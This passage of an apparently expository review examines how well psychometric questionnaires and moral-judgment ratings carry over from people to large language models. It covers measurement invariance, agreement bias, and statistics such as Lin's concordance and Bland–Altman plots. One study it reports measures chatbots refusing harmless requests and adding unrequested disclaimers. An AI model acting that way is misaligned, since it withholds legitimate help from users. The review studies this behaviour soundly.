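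Sühr and colleagues use a personality questionnaire item as their worked example: "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among 470 people, the item had a loading of .60 on open-mindedness. With standardised scores, the square of the loading is the share of variance the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36 per cent of the variance in people's answers. When they gave the questionnaire 100 times to GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613, from 2023), the loading was .25, or about 6 per cent of the variance. For GPT-4, the item loaded almost as highly on neuroticism, at .24.

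This example shows how the method works but gives only limited support for a general conclusion. It covers one item and one old model, and the researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. Their logical point doesn't depend on the example, though. Anyone who says a model is more open-minded than people, or cares less about loyalty, has assumed scalar invariance.

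### Agreement bias

People have some tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10 per cent for the effect. Models have a similar bias, but some lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. The panel had 46 open models and 10 proprietary ones, including three versions each of Claude and GPT-5.4, a Gemini model and Grok 4.2. They added a bias term, *b*, to the measurement model:

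x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

A stronger trait raises ratings on forward-keyed items and lowers them on reverse-keyed items, while the bias shifts both in the same direction. Suppose a model's average rating on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4.2 for forward-keyed items like "I worry about things" and 3.4 for reverse-keyed items like "I keep my cool". The midpoint of the scale is 3, so the model's bias is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8, and its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would have given a trait score of 4.2.

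If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on the forward-keyed items have low averages on the reverse-keyed ones. Across the five traits, the correlation between the two averages ranged from −.69 to −.82 among people and from +.61 to +.81 among models. Meyer and colleagues calculate that bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people.

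Those percentages describe differences between respondents, so they partly depend on how much the models differ in the trait. If training has given most chatbots a similar personality, even a modest bias will account for most of the remaining differences between their answers. The size of the bias is easier to interpret. The proprietary models were as biased as the median person on two traits and about twice as biased on two others. Open models were more biased, and five of them gave the same answer to every item.

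The direction of the bias varied between models, so no single correction can work for all of them. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the direction also varies for yes-or-no questions, and finds extreme leanings even in current reasoning models. It also describes a 2025 study by Braun, with 37,975 question variations, in which models leaned towards "No" in English.

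Agreement bias matters for moral psychology because the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, one of the field's most popular instruments, has no reverse-keyed items. A model that prefers high numbers will appear to care strongly about all five moral foundations. Cronbach's alpha, the usual check for reliability, won't reveal the problem. It rises when a questionnaire's items correlate with each other, and many researchers accept anything above .7. For models, alpha was between .85 and .96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items. On balanced instruments, the correlations between items fell to about zero and alpha became negative.

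If a model shifts every rating up or down by the same amount, the shift cancels out when researchers compare two sets of items on the same scale. Such a shift can't explain why the models in Kirgis' 2025 study rated violations of care as more wrong than people did, and violations of loyalty as less wrong. It could explain, though, why a model seems stricter than people about everything.

Models also differ in whether they will claim to have experiences. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Command R7B. The questionnaires covered subjects as different as empathy, values and well-being, yet a single dimension explained 47.1 per cent of the variation in scores. Models high on this dimension tended to endorse statements about inner life and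 were less inclined to give socially desirable answers. Whether an item was about inner life, how socially desirable it was, and four other item properties together explained only 22.1 per cent of the variance in how strongly items were related to the dimension.

On some moral items, the same rating can mean different things for a person and a model. For example, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire includes the item "I am proud of my country's history". A person who disagrees may place little value on loyalty, but a model may disagree because it has no country.

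### Do moral questionnaires predict what models do?

Researchers can check whether a score predicts behaviour even without testing for invariance. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, using the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and two established questionnaires on sexism and racism. They tested 17 models: four sizes of Gemma 3, four of Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mistral-Large, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments.

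They first checked whether the models' answers stayed the same when the prompt changed in ways that shouldn't matter. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as a sample of 144 Americans. Reversing the answer options changed more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and no model kept more than 72 per cent on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

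Option order doesn't explain all of this inconsistency, because the models ran at their default temperatures and some answers would have changed anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 62 per cent of its answers on the moral questionnaire when the options were reversed, and 67 per cent when a colon at the end of the prompt became a question mark, so most of its inconsistency was probably random. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 98 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire after the punctuation change, so option order clearly mattered there.

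Jung and colleagues then paired each questionnaire with a practical task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted the gender-stereotyped words. For racism, the researchers compared the neighbourhoods models recommended to white and Black people moving to ten American cities. For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured a particular moral foundation, for example by telling someone to obey a boss.

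The questionnaire scores correlated with each other roughly as theory predicts, for example at .47 between sexism and racism, but they did not predict behaviour. Across the 16 models that could do the tasks, the correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour were negative for sexism and racism, and negative or weakly positive for the moral foundations. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters of any model.

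The negative correlations deserve some caution because, with 16 models, a true correlation of zero can easily produce an observed one anywhere between about −.5 and +.5. The behavioural measures also have problems. The list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so letters about women score higher for purely grammatical reasons. In the housing task, Gemma 3 1B showed almost no racial difference and Qwen 2.5 72B showed the largest, but a very small model may look fair only because it doesn't know which neighbourhoods are prosperous. These results don't support predicting a model's behaviour from its questionnaire score, but they are too weak to show that low scores indicate worse behaviour.

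An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), compared two moral instruments. GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) and Claude 2.1 completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about abstract principles, and rated 68 of the concrete violations in the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Each model did both 200 times, half the time starting with the questionnaire. Removing invalid runs left 189 from GPT-4 and 158 from Claude. The researchers also tried Gemini Pro and Llama 2, but got too few usable answers.

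Both models were fairly consistent within most instruments. Average alpha on the vignettes was .72 for GPT-4, .91 for Claude and .87 for people. On the questionnaire it was .81 for GPT-4, .46 for Claude and .74 for people. But questionnaire scores predicted vignette ratings much less well in the models than in people. In people, they explained 17 to 38 per cent of the variance, depending on the foundation, and those who cared more about a foundation in the abstract rated violations of it more harshly. In the models, they explained less than 8 per cent for most foundations and about 10 per cent at best. Claude's purity score predicted its ratings for every foundation, including fairness.

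Nunes and colleagues called the low correlations between the two instruments hypocrisy, but they had treated each run of the same model as a separate participant. A model that always says loyalty matters greatly and always condemns disloyalty is coherent. Yet its answers vary only by chance from run to run, so its scores on one instrument can't predict its scores on the other. The low correlations show that random variation in a model doesn't resemble differences between people, and so aren't evidence that the model contradicts itself.

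### Who counts as an individual

The same difficulty affects any test of invariance. A loading is the covariance between an item and the trait, divided by the variance of the trait, and both are calculated across individuals. A single set of answers from one model therefore has no loadings. Researchers have to decide what to treat as an individual, and they have tried three options.

Repeated runs of one model are the easiest to collect, but they differ only through the random choice of tokens and any earlier answers left in the prompt. Treating whole models as individuals, as Jung, Meyer and colleagues did, gives lasting differences. However, there are few models to study, and many belong to the same family, such as four sizes of Qwen. A low loading across models might also mean only that their developers trained them towards the same answers.

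With **personas**, one model answers as many different people. This comes closest to a human sample, and it suits the claim that models can stand in for participants. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested an ambitious version called a digital twin, in which a language model receives information about a real person, including earlier survey answers, and responds as that person would. They built twins with DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 Plus and gpt-oss-120b, and compared the twins' answers to two personality questionnaires with those of the real people.

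On the first questionnaire, Gemma 4 always reproduced the expected five groups of items, and the other models sometimes did. None of the comparisons between twins and people reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, and the twins' loadings were often stronger, as if the twins fitted the theory of personality better than people do. On the second questionnaire, fewer than half of the items had different loadings, but a researcher would still have to leave out some items before comparing traits.

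More information about a person helped if it was relevant to the trait. Using only answers related to personality worked nearly as well as using everything known about the person, while using age, sex and other demographic details worked much worse. A failure of invariance in personas with little detail may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the model.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found related problems with questionnaires about work. They gave the profiles of real Lithuanian employees to 37 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and open-weight developers. They compared loadings using Tucker's φ, which equals 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional. Because φ can be high by chance when all the loadings are positive, they also calculated it after shuffling the items. On a work engagement scale, the match for 10 of the 37 models was no better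 than shuffled items would give.

### Prediction without a shared trait

A model can predict human ratings without sharing a human trait. To forecast an item mean, it has to produce one number, which researchers can check against people's answers. A formula based on word counts could in principle do the same without valuing loyalty. This answers Sühr and colleagues on the claim that models predict average ratings, because that claim doesn't depend on measurement invariance.

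Zhang and Ma's results show how accurate such predictions can be without invariance. They calculated one correlation across items for each person and another across people for each item. The correlations across items were consistently higher. In a set of 17 tasks from research on judgment and decisions, most correlations across people were below .30, while those across items were medium to large. A twin that gave the average human answer to every item would show a similar pattern, because its answers would reflect which statements people tend to endorse without distinguishing between the people who endorse them and those who don't.

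Simulated answers can have accurate averages and still misrepresent how answers relate to each other. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a statistical model on the simulated employees and used it to predict outcomes for real ones. Its average R² was −0.14, worse than guessing the mean, while the same procedure with real answers reached 0.28. A researcher testing a theory on the simulated data would also have found significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where the human data had none.

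The reply also fails when researchers want to describe a model's values. Kirgis' finding about disloyal acts concerns ratings and doesn't assume a latent trait, but the claim that models value loyalty less does. That claim requires scalar invariance or other evidence, such as the advice models give when loyalty is at stake. The mismatch in motive ratings that Wu and Dreher found shows that people and models can reach similar verdicts on an act while viewing it differently.

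### Instruments built for models

Sühr and colleagues propose starting again with traits that suit AI. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. The 25 models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, and each answered every item 30 times.

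Contreras derived the traits from the answers to the items instead of choosing them in advance, and found five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors easily passed the usual internal checks, with alpha of at least .93 and almost the same loadings in both halves of the data. Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five traits.

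The models' descriptions of themselves showed little correlation with these human ratings, averaging .09 (95 per cent confidence interval −.07 to .18). The correlation was highest for verbosity, at .40, but its interval also included zero. For guardedness it was −.14, even though human ratings were most reliable for this trait. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

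An instrument built for models produces traits on which models differ consistently, so its failure to predict behaviour can't be due to items about parties or national pride. It still has the weakness of asking a model to describe itself. Scenarios avoid some of this, because judging an act is closer to what users ask of a chatbot than rating its own character. But *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models' answers to a values questionnaire had a median rank correlation of only .04 with how the same models completed stories about concrete situations, so results from one format may not hold in another.

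One benchmark has 20 models choose between two defensible actions in a scenario, and scores how often each model favours one side of a cultural value. Changing the role, topic, language or temperature could move scores by more than 20 per cent of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. The order is therefore stable enough to show which of two models leans further towards tradition. Comparing either model with people would require human answers to the same scenarios, and evidence that the choices reflect the same value in people and models.

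## Why a high correlation can hide large disagreements

Even when people and a model use the same scale and mean the same thing by it, researchers have to summarise how well the two sets of ratings agree. Most report Pearson's *r*, which doesn't measure how far apart the ratings are. Suppose people and a model rate the morality of five acts from −4 to +4.

| Act | Human item mean | Model rating | Gap |
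|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing from a friend | −3 | −4 | −1 |
| Breaking a promise | −2 | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| Buying a blue shirt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Returning a lost wallet | 2 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| Nursing a sick neighbour | 3 | 4 | +1 |

The model's ratings have a correlation of .99 with people's, but they differ by a full point on average. The model rates the bad acts as worse than people do and the good acts as better.

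*Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (Vallejos, 2026) explains the difference between agreement and correlation with a graph of one set of ratings against the other. Agreement is how close the points are to the 45° line through the origin, where the two ratings are equal, while correlation is how close they are to any straight line.

### Measuring the gap

Let *h*ᵢ be the human item mean for scenario *i*, *m*ᵢ the model's rating and *n* the number of scenarios. Three simple measures use the gaps directly:

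Signed bias = (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − hᵢ)

Mean absolute error = (1/n) Σᵢ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Mean squared error = (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − hᵢ)²

For the five acts, the signed bias is 0 because the negative gaps cancel the positive ones, but the mean absolute error is 1.0 point. The mean squared error is 1.3, and its square root is 1.14 points. Squaring gives large errors more weight. A model that is two points off on one act and exact on another has the same mean absolute error as a model that is one point off on both, but a higher mean squared error.

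Lin's concordance coefficient, which the statistician Lin introduced in 1989, combines correlation and distance in one number:

ρ_c = 2s_hm / (s_h² + s_m² + (m̄ − h̄)²)

Here s_hm is the covariance of the two sets of ratings, s_h and s_m are their standard deviations, and h̄ and m̄ are their averages. The coefficient equals 1 only if the two ratings in every pair are identical. It is the product of *r* and a penalty for differences in level and spread, which for the five acts is .99 × .93 = .92.

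The mean squared error can be split in a similar way. Rearranging an identity that Pandit and Schuller (2019) use in *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square Error* gives

Mean squared error = (m̄ − h̄)² + (s_m − s_h)² + 2s_m s_h(1 − r)

The first term is the difference in average level, the second is the difference in spread, and the third is scatter around a straight line. For the five acts, they are 0, 1.17 and 0.13. About 90 per cent of the error therefore comes from exaggerated spread, which does not affect *r*.

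A researcher who picks a model by Lin's concordance coefficient alone may choose one that exaggerates over another with equally large errors. Pandit and Schuller proved that a smaller mean squared error doesn't guarantee a higher concordance. For errors of a given size, concordance is highest when the errors push ratings away from the average and lowest when they pull ratings towards it. Suppose the human item means have an average of 0, and one model multiplies them all by 1.5 while another multiplies them by 0.5. Both models have the same mean squared error, but the first, which exaggerates, has a concordance of .92 and the second .80.

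A Bland–Altman plot shows the pattern better than any of these numbers. Its horizontal axis is the average of the two ratings, and its vertical axis is the gap between them. For the five acts, the gaps are negative on the left and positive on the right, so the exaggeration is easy to see. Horizontal lines mark the average gap and the limits of agreement, which are 1.96 standard deviations above and below that average. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about 95 per cent of them should fall between these limits.

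Medical researchers have long used Bland–Altman plots to compare raters. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) gives an example in which one rater is too high for low values and too low for high ones, yet the rank correlation is .94. The disagreement is visible in the Bland–Altman plot but not in the ordinary scatterplot.

### Good acts and bad acts in the same set

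Correlation also depends on which scenarios the researcher chose. Suppose people rate three bad acts −3.2, −3.0 and −2.8 and three good acts 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2. A model rates the same six acts −3.8, −4.0, −3.9, 3.9, 4.0 and 3.8, respectively. The correlation across all six is .998, but within each group of three it is −.5.

The model has only distinguished good acts from bad ones. If a rater could answer only "good" or "bad", scored as 1 and −1, those answers would correlate slightly better with people's ratings of these six acts, at .999. The same is true, or nearly true, of real ratings. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the five scenarios in the opening section's table correlated at .99 with people's, and the good-or-bad rater's answers would too.

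The reason is that *r* compares the size of the errors with the spread of the human ratings. If a model's errors are random and unrelated to the human item means, then

r = s_h / √(s_h² + e²)

where *e* is the standard deviation of the errors. Take errors with a standard deviation of one scale point. If half the acts are near −3 and half near +3, s_h is about 3 and *r* is .95. If the acts are all misdeeds and s_h is 1, *r* is .71, and if they are all misdeeds of similar severity and s_h is 0.5, it is .45. The model is equally accurate each time. A correlation of .95, like the one from 2023, could therefore come from a model that is typically off by the best part of a point, provided the scenarios range widely enough.

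Lin's coefficient doesn't solve this problem. For the six acts, it is .96 overall but −.02 within each group. The mean absolute error is 0.9 both overall and within each group, because it isn't divided by the spread of the human ratings.

A low correlation within a group can mislead too. The three bad acts differ by only 0.4 points, and sampling noise in the human means could easily have put them in the wrong order. The gap of 0.9 points is therefore better evidence that the model misjudges misdeeds than the correlation of −.5, which is weak evidence. A study of which misdeeds people find worst needs scenarios whose human ratings differ more, and it should report the correlation for misdeeds alone. For a mixed set, the good-or-bad rater is also a useful benchmark because it is easy to compute and shows how much of the correlation comes from telling good acts from bad ones.

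### Grizzard's test of ChatGPT

*ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments* (Grizzard et al., *Scientific Reports*, 2025) applied this criticism to real data. According to Ohio State University, where Matthew Grizzard works, the researchers compared text-davinci-003's and GPT-4o's ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the average ratings of 940 people.

The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. They also used fewer distinct values across the 60 situations. One model used nine and the other 16, while the human averages took 57.

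Clumping of this kind limits even how well the model's scores can rank situations. Sixty situations form 1,770 pairs. If the model uses only nine distinct values, at least 171 pairs must tie, and with 16 values at least 84 must. More pairs tie if the model uses the values less evenly. For a tied pair, the scores don't predict which act people will judge more harshly, and Ohio State University reports that some of the tied situations were ones people saw as very different.

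Yet averaging partly explains the contrast between nine and 57. On a scale from −4 to +4, a single whole-number answer can take only nine values, while the average of 100 people's answers can take 801, so one participant's answers would clump too. It would be fairer to compare the human averages with the average of many model answers, or with the probability-weighted rating. Clumping also can't explain the larger gaps. Rounding the human averages to the nearest whole number would move each by at most half a point, and would leave the correlation at about .99 in a set with a wide range of acts.

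The count of 52 is hard to interpret because it depends on how large a gap has to be before it matters. With enough participants, a statistical test will detect a gap of a tenth of a point. Vallejos describes a practice from medicine that psychologists could copy, in which researchers state the largest acceptable difference and judge agreement against it. For moral ratings, that limit might be half a point, chosen before anyone looks at the model's answers.

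### Have newer models improved?

The 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues reports both correlations and errors for its original and newly written scenarios, which were all rated from −4 to +4. Across all scenarios, the mean squared error was 1.92 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1.37 for GPT-4o-mini, 1.00 for GPT-5 and 0.57 for Qwen-3-32B, but the correlations ranged only from .93 to .97. The last column of the table below gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the signed bias on the original scenarios.

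| Model | *r*, original | *r*, new | Mean squared error, original | Mean squared error, new | Signed bias, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .97 | .89 | 1.56 | 2.29 | −0.66 to −0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .97 | .94 | 1.32 | 1.43 | −0.46 to 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | .98 | .95 | 0.90 | 1.10 | −0.22 to 0.23 |
| Qwen-3-32B | .97 | .95 | 0.53 | 0.61 | −0.02 to 0.32 |

The mean squared error on the original scenarios fell by 42 per cent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, with the same people, scenarios and prompt. The correlation rose from .97 to .98, so a researcher who looked only at *r* would have missed most of the improvement. They would also have preferred GPT-5 to Qwen-3-32B, although GPT-5's mean squared error was 70 per cent higher.

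When Dillion and colleagues split the human sample in half at random, the two halves' item means differed by 0.23 points on average, which is roughly as close as one could ask a model to come to the human average. A single participant is much further from it. People's ratings of an original scenario had a standard deviation of 1.32 on average, so one randomly chosen person would have a mean squared error of at least 1.7. All four models had a lower error than that on the original scenarios. GPT-5 therefore estimates the average better than one person's ratings would, but less well than the mean of a few hundred people's ratings.

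It is less clear whether models still exaggerate. Dillion and colleagues tested for directional bias by using paired t-tests to check whether the average gap differed from zero. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a significant bias on the original scenarios, towards harsher ratings, and no model showed one on the new scenarios. Dillion and colleagues suggest that newer models may be better at capturing human moral judgments than the ones Grizzard tested.

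But this test can't detect the fault that Grizzard found. If a model rates good acts too high and bad acts too low, the gaps between its ratings and people's cancel, as they do for the five acts at the start of this section. GPT-4o-mini passed the test in both sets, even though it gave more extreme ratings than people to all five scenarios in the opening section, two good and three bad.

Another weakness of the t-test, as Vallejos points out, is that its result depends heavily on variances. GPT-4o-mini's average gap on the original scenarios was about −0.2, which was not significant because its gaps varied so much. With gaps as consistent as Qwen-3-32B's, the same average would have been significant. A less accurate model can therefore pass the test more easily.

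The published figures contain some evidence about exaggeration. GPT-5's signed bias on the original scenarios was almost exactly zero, so its mean squared error of 0.90 must come from the other two terms, spread and scatter. Ratings between −4 and +4 can't have a standard deviation above 4. If GPT-5's ratings had the same spread as people's, a correlation of .98 would therefore allow a mean squared error of at most 0.64, or 0.80 after allowing for rounding in the correlation. So the spreads must have differed. The figures don't show which was wider, but GPT-5's probably was, because averaging the ratings of people who disagree moves an item's mean towards the middle, and a single model answer involves no such averaging.

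GPT-5's interval also implies that its individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 0.96. If the gaps were roughly normally distributed, the limits of agreement run from about −1.9 to +1.9 points for GPT-5 and from about −1.3 to +1.6 for Qwen-3-32B. GPT-5 could therefore give a rating anywhere from about −4 to 0 to an act that people rate −2, even though its correlation is .98.

The two studies are difficult to compare on clumping. Dillion and colleagues asked the models for ratings with two decimal places, which removes one cause of clumping, though a model can still give some decimals more often than others. Grizzard also used a different set of scenarios. The safest conclusion is that the typical gap is smaller in GPT-5 than in GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini, and that some exaggeration probably remained in the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025. Averaging the gaps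 separately for good and bad acts would easily show whether any newer model still exaggerates.

### Choosing a statistic

| Question | Statistic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model put acts in the same order as people? | Rank correlation, for good and bad acts separately | Ignores the size of every gap |
| Could a straight-line correction turn its ratings into people's? | Pearson's *r* | Rises with the range of the scenarios |
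| Is it harsher or more lenient overall? | Signed bias, with an interval | Opposite gaps cancel |
| Does it exaggerate? | Signed bias for good and bad acts separately | Needs enough acts of each kind |
| How far off is a typical rating? | Mean absolute error | Has no direction |
| Does it make a few very large mistakes? | Mean squared error | One scenario can dominate it |
| How good are order and distance together? | Lin's coefficient | Rises with the range, and is lenient towards exaggeration |

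Separate averages are useful for other divisions too. The main finding of Kirgis's 2025 study was that models were harsher than people about some moral foundations and more lenient about others. A single signed bias across all 116 scenarios would have partly hidden this, because differences in opposite directions offset each other.

Errors in scale points are only comparable between scales of similar length. On the family and gender questions from 32 countries, the mean squared error was 0.43 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for Llama-3.3-70B. Both were lower than any model's error on the moral scenarios, even though the correlations were much weaker. People answered the family and gender questions on shorter scales, for example from 1 to 5, where a miss of one point is a quarter of the range instead of an eighth, as on the moral scenarios. Dividing the mean absolute error by the length of the scale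 makes the two sets easier to compare, though a model can still get a small error by guessing the middle if people's averages lie close together.

A correct ranking is enough when a researcher will only use the order. If a psychologist has 200 draft scenarios and wants the 20 that people will find worst, it doesn't matter whether the model rates those 20 at −3 or −4. The psychologist should still check the order within the kind of scenario the study will use, because mixing good acts in with the misdeeds would raise the correlation without improving the selection.

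A high correlation is also enough if the researcher has some human ratings to correct the model's ratings with. For the five invented acts, the best-fitting straight line multiplies each model rating by 0.67, which reduces the mean absolute error from 1.0 to 0.27 points. The researcher should fit the line on one set of scenarios and measure the error on another.

Agreement in ranking is not enough when a decision depends on a particular rating. Suppose a website uses the model's ratings to remove stories about any act rated below −3. People gave the broken promise −2 and the model gave it −3.5, so the site would remove a story about an act that its readers find only moderately bad. The site's owners could not have predicted this mistake from a correlation of .99.

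## Whether the scenarios are the same, and whether the model has seen them

The statistics in the previous section compare a human rating with a model's rating of the same scenario, but often the scenarios don't match exactly. The model may have rated only some of them, or edited versions. Its training data may have included the scenarios or the human results. The scenarios may also cover so little of morality that even perfect agreement would support only a narrow conclusion.

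### Averages over different scenarios

Suppose a psychologist publishes 60 scenarios that people have rated for wrongness from 0 to 4. To save money, a researcher gives a model only the 20 most serious ones.

| Scenarios | Number | Human average | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 20 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Moderate | 20 | 2.5 | not asked |
| Minor | 20 | 1.6 | not asked |
| Everything rated | 60 by people, 20 by the model | 2.5 | 3.4 |

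The bottom row makes the model look 0.9 points harsher than people, but on the 20 shared scenarios there is no difference at all. Let F be the full set and S the part of it that the model rated, and let H and M be the human and model averages. Then

M_S − H_F = (M_S − H_S) + (H_S − H_F)

The first bracket is the difference between the model and people on the same acts, which is 0 here. The second bracket is 0.9 only because the researcher picked the worst acts.

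The same mistake can hide a real difference. If the model had rated only the 20 minor acts and averaged 2.5, its average would have matched the human average for the full set, even though it rated those acts 0.9 points more harshly than people did.

A human average from a published summary may cover different scenarios from the model's average, and averages from two studies may differ in the same way. For example, Nunes and colleagues used 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes and Kirgis used all 116, so their average wrongness ratings are not comparable. A correlation between human and model ratings avoids this mismatch because it leaves out any scenario without a model rating.

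Scenarios also drop out of a comparison when a model refuses to answer or answers in the wrong format, and they may not be missing at random. When Dillion and colleagues asked Qwen-3-32B what proportion of people would choose each rating, it gave usable answers for 47 of the 72 new scenarios but only 34 of the 72 originals. They repeated their comparison of methods on the 73 scenarios for which every method had worked. Asking for proportions still did worse than repeated sampling on one measure of distance and slightly better on two others, so the missing scenarios had not caused the mixed result.

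### Small edits with large effects

Researchers often edit scenarios to fit a prompt or to make them new to the model. Schröder and colleagues showed how much a small edit can matter. They put 30 scenarios from the 2023 comparison into a common format, then wrote a second version of each with nearly the same words but a different meaning. One edit changed a single letter, so that someone cut off an elder's beard "to shave him" instead of "to shame him".

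They expected people to respond to the meaning and models to respond to the wording. They argued that because a model learns to continue text, its good performance should carry over to text with similar wording, but not necessarily to text with a similar meaning.

They recruited 400 Americans, of whom 374 passed an attention check. Each person saw either the original scenarios or the reworded ones, in random order, and rated how ethical they were from −4 to +4. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur the same instructions, along with some example scenarios and their ratings, and had each model answer every question ten times. They told both the people and the models that some behaviours might seem bizarre, and asked for a rating anyway.

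| | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, rewordings | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

People rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.60 and a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81. In the beard scenario, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48 when shaming was changed to shaving, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on about 10 million answers from 160 psychology experiments, did no better than the original Llama.

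Some of the fall in correlation occurred because people's ratings varied less across the rewordings than across the originals. Most of the originals were clearly good or clearly bad, and people's mean ratings of them had a standard deviation of 2.9, compared with 1.3 for the rewordings. If a model's errors had stayed the same size, the smaller spread alone would have lowered a correlation of .99 to about .95, and one of .97 to about .87. The actual correlations were far lower, and GPT-4o-mini's mean absolute error rose from 0.9 points to 2.8.

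Researchers who edit the scenarios but keep the old human ratings can overestimate how closely a model matches people. In the same data, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded scenarios had a correlation of .98 with people's ratings of the originals, but .53 with the ratings of people who had read the rewordings. Without new participants, Schröder and colleagues could have concluded that the model handled the rewordings almost perfectly.

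### Were the rewordings too confusing?

Dillion and colleagues replied that some of these rewordings make little sense. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another someone closes the lift door on an elderly mosquito. If people aren't sure what a sentence means, their average rating is a poor target for a model.

For their test, they reworded 72 of the 2023 scenarios to change how much an act helped or harmed, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the person acted intentionally. These are the new scenarios in the previous section's table. The four models' correlations with people were .89 to .95 on these scenarios, slightly lower than on the originals. The models' average error was only 0.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.20).

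Participants also rated how confusing each scenario was. The rewordings by Schröder and colleagues averaged 2.70, the new ones 1.58, and both sets of originals about 1.45. People also disagreed more about the Schröder rewordings, with an average standard deviation of 1.66 compared with 1.37 for the new ones.

Dillion and colleagues then calculated how much larger the models' error was on each Schröder rewording than on its original. They used regression to estimate how large this gap would have been if the two versions had been equally confusing and people had disagreed about them equally.

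| Differences held constant | Extra error on the rewordings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 0.69 to 1.47 |
| Confusion | 0.63 | 0.06 to 1.20 |
| Confusion and the spread of human ratings | 0.44 | −0.21 to 1.08 |

They concluded that unstable human judgments probably explained much of the models' poor results on these items. Confusion does seem to explain some of the gap, but the last row is weaker evidence than it looks because its interval includes both zero and 1.08, the gap before any adjustment. Thirty pairs are too few to tell whether the adjustments removed the whole gap or none of it.

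Adjusting for the spread of human ratings may also remove part of the effect the test is meant to measure. People can disagree about an act because the sentence is unclear or because the act is controversial. The campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners is easy to understand, yet in the data from Schröder and colleagues it had the largest standard deviation of all 30 rewordings, at 2.93. Adjusting for spread partly discounts a model's error on it. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that the spread reflects real disagreement as well as noise.

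In the study by Schröder and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was off by 2.8 points on average, which is too much for noise in the human averages to explain. About 187 people rated each version, so with a typical standard deviation of 2.2, an item mean has a standard error of about 0.16 points.

The two studies also tested different models. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini appear in both, and Dillion and colleagues pooled the results from their four models when they estimated the gap. In Schröder and colleagues' published ratings, the gap for GPT-4o-mini alone is 1.9 points. The pooled figure of 1.08 suggests that other models did better, or that the simpler prompt, which had no examples, helped. The pooled figure doesn't show whether GPT-5 would still favourably rate a campaign to free rightly convicted people.

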